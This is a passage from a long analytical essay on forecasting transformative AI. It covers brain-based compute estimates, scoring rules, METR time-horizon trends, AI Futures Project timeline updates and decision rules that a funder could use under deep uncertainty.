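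| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he would find reasonable | Biological anchors | Survey of AI researchers | History of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | More than 10% | About 20% | 8% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% | About 50% by 2055 | About 50% | 13% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | About 80% | About 70% | 20% |

The biological anchors and the survey gave similar probabilities, so someone who already trusted the survey could learn little from the brain-based model. The model was more useful for countering the common feeling that transformative AI was far off and could be ignored.

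In 2021, Karnofsky said he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the probability for 2036 above 50%. In the December 2025 discussion, he wrote that he was above 50% for that year himself, and "indeed by 2031 or so".

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human software engineering staff. By the summer, the AI Futures Project had shortened its timelines slightly further. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its author's probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%.

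These milestones are less demanding than transformative AI as Cotra defined it. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out that her definition requires AI capable of making the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, and still thought a median of around 2050 was reasonable by that standard. So although Karnofsky no longer accepts his ceiling, we can't yet say it was wrong.

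Karnofsky's floor of 10% for 2036 has held up, unlike his ceiling of 50%. The brain figure supported the floor more than the ceiling, because an estimate of how much compute is enough can't rule out an earlier arrival. He needed other arguments for the ceiling, such as the possibility that 15 years was too short to assemble the right training data.

The floor also depends on the assumption that something like existing methods would work at a large enough scale, which Yudkowsky called "probably false". Karnofsky replied that a slightly modified version of this assumption was probably true. In answer to Yudkowsky's comparison with the brain's 20 watts, he said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and had begun to show insect-like abilities at around the time it used as much power as an insect. He thought that computation, unlike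 power, had roughly this relationship to ability. The correlation is loose, but the gains from larger training runs since 2021 are consistent with it.

### Scoring a bold guess

A scoring rule can measure what someone gains or loses by adopting a central estimate. Forecasters often use the logarithmic score for predictions of a quantity. Each forecaster spreads probability over the possible answers, and the score is the natural logarithm of the probability density they gave to the correct answer, here measured per order of magnitude. Higher scores are better. Like the squared-error rule, the logarithmic score is strictly proper.

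Suppose one forecaster adopts a bell curve over exponents, centred on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Another uses a flat distribution that gives equal probability to each of the 13 orders of magnitude from 10¹² to 10²⁵. If the true requirement is 10¹⁶, the bell curve's density there is 0.176 and the flat distribution's is 1/13, or 0.0769:

difference in score = ln(0.176 ÷ 0.0769) ≈ 0.83

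If the true requirement is 10²¹, the bell curve's density is only 0.00222:

difference in score = ln(0.00222 ÷ 0.0769) ≈ −3.55

The table gives the same comparison for other possible answers.

| True requirement (FLOP/s) | Bell curve's score minus flat distribution's score |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | +0.45 |
| 10¹⁵ | +0.95 |
| 10¹⁶ | +0.83 |
| 10¹⁸ | −0.17 |
| 10²¹ | −3.55 |
| 10²⁵ | −11.55 |

Between 10¹² and 10²⁵, the bell curve wins if the answer lies within about 2.8 orders of magnitude of 10¹⁵. In that range it can win by at most 0.95, but it can lose by far more. Outside the range, the flat distribution gives the answer no chance at all, so its score is minus infinity and the bell curve wins by an unlimited amount. If 10¹⁶ and 10²¹ were the only possible answers, and *p* were the probability of 10¹⁶, the two forecasters would expect to do equally well when:

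*p* × 0.83 = (1 − *p*) × 3.55

This gives a *p* of about 81%, above which the bell curve has the better expected score. Someone who gave 10²¹ a 10% chance should choose the bell curve, while someone who gave it a 25% chance should choose the flat distribution. The scoring rule can't determine which of them is right, because they disagree about how much biological detail matters.

A wider bell curve reduces the risk. With a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude instead of two, the gain at 10¹⁶ falls to 0.49, but the loss at 10²¹ falls to 1.45. The break-even probability drops to about 75%. This is a good reason to adopt a central estimate with a wide spread, since narrowing the curve adds little to the gain.

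None of this shows that a central estimate does better than suspending judgement. Someone who fully suspends judgement gives no probabilities and so has no score to compare, whereas the flat distribution assigns specific probabilities. It gives a 31% chance that the requirement is above 10²¹ FLOP/s, three times the highest probability Carlsmith allows, and no chance that it is below 10¹², where the bell curve puts about 7%. Its median is 10¹⁸·⁵, and using that instead of 10¹⁵ in Cotra's formula would delay the forecast date by about 6 to 11 years, depending on the growth rate.

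The score would also be as hard to determine as the outcome of a bet on whether 10¹⁵ is enough. In practice, we can score only the dates that forecasters derive from their brain figures, and those dates depend at least as much on growth rates as on the brain figures.

### When a median becomes an organisation's view

An organisation may find it harder than a person does to treat a central estimate as provisional. In a December 2025 post, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting Cotra's median, which was about 30 years away when she published it, control its funding. He said staff had told him in person that the organisation's views were represented by her report and one by Carlsmith, which put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He said they had also told him that applicants should expect funding decisions to follow roughly those views.

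Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. He didn't think it was enough that the organisation tolerated dissent or acknowledged a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared such statements to those of a passenger in an expensive suit who interrupts the evacuation of a sinking ship to announce a 10% chance that it will sink within a week.

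A researcher who had worked at CHAI, a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median of about 30 years fairly described Open Philanthropy's view in 2020. But the researcher doubted that this had much effect on technical grants, since people usually prefer to plan for short timelines, where they can have more influence. Open Philanthropy's staff had also refused to tell CHAI what they believed about one question, so that the researchers there wouldn't adjust their opinions to match.

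Another commenter cited a 2016 statement in which Karnofsky put the chance of AGI within 20 years above 10% and said this was important to how highly he prioritized AI risk. The commenter thought that Open Philanthropy would have made very different grants if it had planned only for AI more than 30 years away. Karnofsky added that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had been plenty to justify urgent action. He thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions, because many of them wanted less work on policy.

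Yudkowsky also cited Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for essays that challenged its views on AI, complaining that all the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. In a comment on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a staff member wrote, "I wouldn't model Open Phil as having a single view", and said that sceptical winners were unsurprising because the judges wanted challenges to the organisation's position. Open Philanthropy also warned readers not to treat the winners as a sign of its settled preferences. These replies don't fully answer the complaint, since an essay arguing that AI would arrive much sooner would also have challenged its position.

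Open Philanthropy's defenders have the better evidence on funding. They cite a published statement from 2016 and describe how staff planned, while Yudkowsky relies mainly on private conversations and on how the organisation looked from outside. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* says that the report "probably" made policies worse but doesn't identify a grant that the report changed. Still, many of the defenders' claims are recollections by people close to the organisation, and nobody in the discussion checked them against its grants.

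People did come to treat the median as Open Philanthropy's view. Cotra had described the draft as a work in progress that didn't represent the organisation's institutional view, and Karnofsky's own published median was 2060. Yet even a defender accepted "about 30 years" as a summary of what the organisation believed, and said that some communities had deferred to it heavily.

Forecasts of earlier dates were less visible. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality because they feared that openness would draw others into AI without persuading them of the danger.

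The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described an exercise he ran in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people each drew a probability curve for when AGI would arrive, without seeing the others' curves. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the median of those dates was 2034. If more forecasts like these had been public in 2020, readers would have had less reason to treat Cotra's date as the view of everyone around her.

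Yudkowsky advised that "you can do better by saying 'I don't know'" than by publishing a lot of wrong claims. But a commenter still inferred a median for him, between 2028 and 2030, and compared it with Cotra's. The commenter based it on two half-joking remarks. In 2017 Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and in December 2022 he had tweeted that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. The inferred median may prove more accurate than Cotra's, but it had no stated spread and no inputs that anyone could check.

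## Do brain estimates still matter when AI progress can be measured directly?

In 2020, when Cotra built her model, AI systems could do so little professional work that forecasters had no good way to measure how far the systems were from doing all of it. Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and makes forecasts from the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's measurements and the AI Futures Project's model have been two of the main sources for AI timelines since 2025, and neither uses a figure for the brain's computing power.

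### Time horizons

Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced METR's measure, timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A five-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works on them.

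From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take another 2.6 doublings. If the trend holds, models will get there around September 2027.

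The trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. A bigger worry is that METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

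Cotra's forecasts show how noisy the measurements can be. In January 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and she guessed the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she already felt her forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it comes from different tasks.

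This kind of forecast still depends on computing power, but not on brain estimates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that time horizons grow in proportion to the computing power that developers spend on research and training. Using OpenAI's own projections, in which spending growth slows after about 2028, they find that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Their model assumes that new algorithms depend on computing power for experiments rather than on researchers' labour. The model would therefore fail if AI systems began to speed up research by themselves, as the AI Futures Project expects.

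### The assumption that replaces the brain figure

Forecasting a date for AGI from time horizons requires deciding how long a horizon is long enough. The AI Futures Project's model still uses the two lines of Moravec's graph. The rising line is effective compute, and the flat line is now the effective compute needed for an automated coder, which could replace a company's software engineers. After the lines cross, the model simulates how much faster research becomes as AI takes over more of it.

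The original version used time horizons to set the requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he required from three years to one (at an 80% success rate) because a single new model had impressed him, as the AI Futures Project explained. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that cut makes the date when models meet the requirement about six months earlier, and a hundredfold disagreement about the required horizon would shift the date by two years.

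In August 2026 they added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially:

months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and so a date of May 2028. The table shows the results for other inputs the authors discuss.

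| Uplift today | Uplift required | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2, the top of a METR study's range | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04, the bottom of that range | 20 | May 2030 |

Changing the requirement, which takes the place of the brain figure, moves the date by only four months, while changing the present uplift moves it by more than two and a half years. That is still a large uncertainty, but the uplift is happening now, so researchers can in principle measure it, although they haven't yet measured it well. Anthropic's employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, while METR thinks its own numbers are too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join the study.

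Replacing the brain figure hasn't made forecasters agree. In August, the three authors' medians for an automated coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland, whose median was January 2030, gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

### The November 2026 update

Three months later they changed their minds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%.

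All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The authors also looked at only the simulated futures from their existing model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and the median date in those was February 2027.

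The February date deserves less weight than the others. When a model assigns a probability of less than 4% to something that then happens, the model may be wrong in ways that filtering can't correct, and the futures that remain after filtering are unusual. The authors looked for the mistake and couldn't settle on an explanation. The observation is also uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

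AI research also requires judgement, which is harder to measure than coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast based mainly on checkable tasks could miss this obstacle.

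Even so, it is better to be uncertain about the level at which AI research becomes automated than about the brain's FLOP/s. Plausible values for that level move the date by months or a few years, and a wrong assumption can show up quickly. Evidence contradicted the August forecast in less than three months, whereas nobody has managed a comparable test of Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s since 2020. However, the new forecasts aren't very independent of each other, because they rely heavily on METR's measurements and on data from one company.

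### Learning from training runs

People who started with a brain estimate can update it too. Cotra did this in 2020, when she gave less weight to the possibility that training needs little computing power, because no company had succeeded with that little.

Since then, the largest training runs have gone far beyond the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, the total a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs by age 32. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model known to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, the largest run of December 2026 would exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, but no developer seems to have confirmed a finished run of that size. A commenter replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) suggested about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and 1.5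 × 10²⁷ for a larger model that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027.

For an illustration, suppose that someone multiplies the lifetime figure by 100 because AI systems learn less efficiently than people. They represent their uncertainty about the training compute for human-level AI as a bell curve over exponents, centred on 10²⁶ FLOP with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Then a run of 10²⁷ FLOP fails to produce human-level AI, so they rule out everything below that:

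1. The cut is a third of a standard deviation above the centre, so it removes 63% of the curve and leaves 37%.
2. The new median has half of the remainder, or 18.5% of the original curve, above it.
3. That point is 0.9 standard deviations above the centre, or 2.7 orders of magnitude, which gives about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The next table repeats the calculation with other starting points.

| Centre of the original curve | Standard deviation | Median after the cut |
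|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 orders of magnitude | 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 orders of magnitude | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 3 orders of magnitude | 2.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 orders of magnitude | 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 orders of magnitude | 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Two people whose estimates were originally centred 10,000-fold apart now have medians 16-fold apart. If training compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the dates their medians imply differ by less than two years instead of six. The width of the curve now matters about as much as its centre, and neuroscience provides much less evidence about the width.

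### Where to make the cut

Cutting the curve at the size of the largest run assumes that the requirement stays fixed, but better algorithms keep lowering it. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (reported in Chinese by 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), Kaplan (2026) thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. If so, a failed 10²⁷ FLOP run with old algorithms wouldn't rule out success at 10²⁶ FLOP with new ones.

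One solution is to express all the compute figures in terms of a single year's algorithms. Suppose the curve describes the requirement with 2020 algorithms, as Cotra's did, and algorithms have since improved threefold a year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so the curve should be cut there. The new median is 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or 1.2 × 10²⁸ with today's. That is 12 times the largest run, compared with about 50 times in the simpler calculation. However, this cut removes 90% of the original curve, which is a good reason to doubt the curve as a whole.

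There is also no single number for converting 2026 FLOP into 2020 FLOP, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵.

A training run can also fail for reasons other than its size. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 after initial training, but o3 scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability. Kaplan uses the comparison to show how much reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can add. A large run that fell short might have succeeded with better later training, so it would be safer to reduce the probability below the cut than to remove it all, as Cotra did in 2020.

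The cut also assumes that human-level AI doesn't exist yet, which depends on what counts as human-level. Someone impressed by horizons of 27 hours, or by recent proofs in mathematics, could reasonably say that it does. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Someone who is unsure can keep some probability below the cut. In the first example, a 20% chance that existing AI qualifies lowers the median from 5 × 10²⁸ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 50%, the median falls to the size of the largest run.

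### Questions that still need a brain estimate

Direct measurement works only for systems that exist. Researchers who want to know how much computing power a brain emulation would need have nothing to measure yet, so they still depend on estimates like Sandberg and Bostrom's. Shiller's projection of how many digital minds future chips could support needs a similar assumption.

We can now estimate the number of ordinary AI workers without relying on brain estimates. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run on the chips produced from 2025 through 2027. It projects the number of chips from shipments of the memory they contain, then multiplies it by the number of agents each chip can run at once. With the best current models, the agents could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper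 model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure rises to 8 billion.

These numbers differ by a factor of less than 60, while Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain would make the count uncertain by a factor of 10,000. But Li and Bye count hours, and an hour of an agent's work isn't necessarily worth an hour of a person's. A brain estimate can instead be used to work out roughly how many workers the same chips could run if each one matched a human. Anyone who uses it this way should give the whole range.

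Brain estimates can also suggest how far algorithms could still improve. If a person learns what they know with 10²⁴ FLOP, and AI systems trained with 10²⁶ FLOP still fall short of people, then at least a hundredfold improvement should be possible, which would take about four years if algorithms improved threefold each year. With a brain figure of 10¹³ FLOP/s, at least a 10,000-fold improvement should be possible, which would take more than eight years at that rate. With a figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the comparison wouldn't show any room for improvement.

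The calculation leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth, which developers would have to supply in some other way. It also can't show where improvement must stop, because the brain figure isn't a minimum. Still, the amount of room left for improvement matters a great deal to anyone asking, as Davidson does, whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware.

Brain estimates matter for regulation too. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as a threshold for their strictest rules on AI developers, and backslashN worries that falling compute requirements will undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Measurements of current models can show how quickly the requirement is falling. The lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in those laws, is one of the few clues to how much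 further it could fall.

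## When do the two responses lead to different decisions?

A view about the brain's computing power matters in practice only if it changes what someone does. In an invented example, a funder has money to spend on reducing the risks of advanced AI, but doesn't know how much computing power human-level AI will need. The true figure for the brain is about 10¹³ FLOP/s in the low case, 10¹⁵ (the central estimate) in the middle case, and 10¹⁷ in the high case. With Cotra's formula and recent growth in effective compute, human-level AI arrives about three and a half years earlier in the low case than in the middle case, and about three and a half years later in the high case.

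The funder can choose between three plans:

- The **central plan** puts all the money into projects that will pay off around the middle date.
- **Waiting** keeps the money until researchers have settled how much computing power is needed.
- The **split programme** divides the money among projects suited to early, middle and late dates.

The payoffs below are in arbitrary units of good done. The expected values assume probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% for the low, middle and high cases.

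| Plan | Low | Middle | High | Expected value | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central plan | 2 | 10 | 4 | 7.2 | 2 | 5 |
| Waiting | 0 | 3 | 8 | 3.4 | 0 | 7 |
| Split programme | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 | 3 |

The central plan's expected value is 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2. Regret is the difference between a plan's payoff and the best payoff available in the same case. In the low case, the best payoff is 7 and the central plan's is 2, so its regret is 5.

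The two responses lead to different decisions here. A funder who adopts a central estimate with these probabilities should choose the central plan, which has the highest expected payoff. A funder who suspends judgement has no probabilities for calculating expected payoffs, but can still compare worst payoffs or largest regrets, and the split programme is best on both. Suspending judgement doesn't lead to waiting, because waiting is worst on all three measures.

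### How much confidence the central plan needs

Suppose the low and high cases are equally likely, and let *p* be the probability of the middle case. Then:

central plan = 3 + 7*p*

split programme = 6.5 + 0.5*p*

The central plan is better when *p* is above 3.5 ÷ 6.5, or about 54%. Below that, a funder who uses a central estimate should choose the split programme, just like one who suspends judgement.

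Whether *p* is above 54% depends on how wide the funder's spread is and how far off the estimate can be before the central plan stops working well. The bell curve used earlier, with a median of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, gives the middle case a 54% probability if that case includes every requirement within a factor of 30 of the median. At recent growth rates, a factor of 30 moves the forecast date by about two and a half years. The central plan is therefore the better choice if it would still work well with AI arriving two and a half years early or late. With a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, it would have to work well with AI arriving almost four years early or late.

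A grant to train researchers might pass that test, while a campaign timed for one session of a legislature probably wouldn't. The real tolerance has to be larger, because this calculation covers uncertainty about the brain but not about growth.

### When the probability is a range

A funder with an imprecise credence might say only that *p* is between 40% and 70%. The expected values at the two ends are:

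| Plan | *p* = 40% | *p* = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Central plan | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Waiting | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Split programme | 6.7 | 6.85 |

A common rule for this situation is maximality. As *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains, you prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution you take seriously, and you may choose any option you don't rank below another. The central plan does better at one end of the range and the split programme at the other, so the funder may choose either. Waiting does worse than the split programme throughout the range, so the rule still excludes it.

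Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast maximality with two other rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. E-admissibility permits an option only if it is the best one for at least one probability in the set. Γ-maximin picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. All three rules exclude an option if some alternative has a higher expected value for every probability in the set, so they exclude waiting.

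Maximality and E-admissibility can still permit different choices. Suppose the funder could also put half the money into each of the two surviving plans, at an administrative cost of 0.1 units. For every value of *p*, at least one of the two plans beats this mixture, so E-admissibility excludes it. But neither plan beats it across the whole range, so maximality permits it. E-admissibility seems the better rule here, since the funder knows the mixture isn't the best choice for any value of *p*.

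Γ-maximin selects the split programme, whose expected value never falls below 6.7. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares this rule to a game against nature, in which nature picks the distribution that is worst for the player. It also describes a rule that ranks options by their best expected value, and that rule would select the central plan. Two funders with the same credences can therefore choose differently because one is cautious and the other hopeful.

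The case against waiting is weaker if the low and high cases aren't equally likely. One member of the committee of three described earlier had a median of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If the middle case covers everything within a factor of 30 of 10¹⁵, this member gives the high case a probability of 77%. Under this member's probabilities, waiting is worth 6.8 and the split programme 6.2. A funder who takes this member seriously may therefore wait under either maximality or E-admissibility.

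### What would make waiting win

Waiting does well only in the high case, and even there it beats the split programme by just 2 units. It loses by 4 in the middle case and by 7 in the low case, where AI arrives before the funder has spent anything. Waiting is therefore the better of the two only when:

2 × P(high) > 4 × P(middle) + 7 × P(low)

This requires a probability of more than two-thirds for the high case, and more than seven-ninths if the rest goes to the low case.

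Changing one payoff can change which plan has the higher expected value. Suppose researchers could settle the question early enough for the funder to spend all the money well before the middle date. Waiting's payoff in the middle case might then be 10 instead of 3. With the original probabilities, its expected value would rise from 3.4 to 7.6, above the central plan's 7.2. A cautious funder would still choose the split programme, because waiting's worst payoff would still be 0 and its largest regret 7. If only waiting's payoff in the high case changed, it would have to rise from 8 to more than 27 for waiting to overtake the central plan.

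So the case for waiting depends mainly on how soon an answer will come, and the long dispute about biological detail isn't encouraging.

### Planning without a best guess

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for people who can't agree on probabilities. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, present it as an alternative to using models and data to describe a best-estimate future. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

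1. The people involved list their aims, their possible plans and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model many times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each plan fails.
4. Everyone discusses which failures matter most and what it would cost to avoid them.
5. They use what they have learned to design better plans, and test those too.

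The goal is a plan that does well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even if it is seldom the best. In an early application, RAND researchers compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they chose 1,611 combinations of values that all reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten. Using both taxes and subsidies was the robust choice. It kept regret low in a wide range of futures and had the smallest maximum regret.

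A funder could do the same with a model like Cotra's by varying the brain figure, the horizon length and the growth rates together. The useful output would be a threshold, such as the 54% in the example, rather than a date. Two colleagues who give the middle case 20% and 50% can agree on the split programme without resolving their disagreement, but colleagues at 50% and 60% would still have to argue because the threshold falls between their estimates. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that this approach can also repair strained conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public.

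The method can rely on probabilities without stating them. One common test of robustness counts the futures in which a plan's regret stays within some limit. If the limit is 2 units, the split programme passes in two of the three cases, and the other plans pass in one each. But if we divide the middle case into three narrower cases with the same payoffs, the central plan passes in three of the five cases and the split programme in two. The division changes which plan does best because counting cases amounts to treating them as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise this kind of worry about the RAND approach, asking whether its appeal depends on an unstated use of probabilities. With a limit of 3 units, the split programme passes in every case, so the result doesn't depend on how we divide them.

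### Triggers for changing the plan

In adaptive planning, people also decide in advance what would justify a change of course. Dutch water managers plan flood defences this way. They first work out how much sea-level rise each defence can cope with (say, one metre for the first and two for its replacement), and only then use climate scenarios to estimate when each will become inadequate. They also monitor the water and start the next project early enough to finish it in time.

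A funder can likewise ask how early AI would have to arrive for its current grants to fail, and what would warn of such an early arrival. A good warning sign leaves enough time to act and produces few missed signals or false alarms.

Acting in time is hard because the right trigger depends on how fast AI's time horizon grows. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete half the time. Suppose new grants take two years to have any effect, and the funder wants them in place before the horizon reaches a working year, or about 2,000 hours. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, the horizon would grow elevenfold in two years, so the trigger should be about 185 hours. At the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, it would grow a hundredfold, so the trigger should be about 20 hours, which public models have already passed. If the newer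 rate holds, a funder who kept the 185-hour trigger would get one year's warning instead of two.

Triggers therefore need revising when growth rates change. They also shouldn't depend on a single measurement, since the horizons of individual models are so uncertain. A funder might wait until two models, or results from two kinds of test, meet the trigger before moving money.

An experiment on how much biological detail matters would be a good trigger for revising the brain estimate. If a simulation of a small animal behaved correctly with simple neurons and did not improve when researchers added chemistry, the funder could shift money towards work that assumes earlier dates. Writing this trigger down beforehand would also make it harder for a provisional median to become an organisation's official view.

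### What a better brain estimate would be worth

The example can put a price on such research. Suppose a study could tell the funder for certain which case is true, before any of the payoffs had shrunk. The funder would choose the split programme in the low case, the central plan in the middle case and waiting in the high case:

0.2 × 7 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.0

Without the study, the best plan is worth 7.2 units, so perfect information adds 1.8. Real studies are sometimes wrong, and the next table assumes that a wrong result is equally likely to indicate either of the other two cases.

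| How often the study is right | Expected value with the study | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| 80% of the time | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 60% of the time | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| A third of the time (guessing) | 7.2 | 0 |

If payoffs are proportional to spending, a funder with $100 million could pay up to about $11 million for the study that is right 80% of the time, and up to $20 million for the perfect one. A delay that reduced the payoffs by the same percentages would also cancel the gains.

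Waiting is never the funder's best option after the 80% study. A high result raises the probability of the high case from 20% to 67%, but the split programme is still slightly better than waiting. The study is useful because the funder would switch from the central plan after a low or high result.

The funder could put half the money into the split programme now and allocate the other half according to the result of the 80% study. The expected value is 7.45, compared with 7.2 for the central plan. This approach does worst in the high case, where it averages 5.9, almost as much as the split programme's 6. The central plan becomes better if the delay reduces the value of the second half by more than about 6%.

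These prices are for research that can distinguish between cases that differ by a factor of 100. A better count of synapses would usually change the estimate by less than that, so it would seldom change the decision. Research on biological detail might. Even an exact figure for the computing power needed to match the brain would leave the date uncertain, and most funders would probably gain more by paying for better measurements of current AI systems.

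### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay also published by the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord (2026) makes a similar argument about forecast dates. He thinks most people should spread their credence over a wide range of dates instead of debating whether timelines are "short" or "long", because well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident that one camp is right. Many of these experts also have wide distributions, which they hide when they give a single year.

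Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. By this forecast, anyone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

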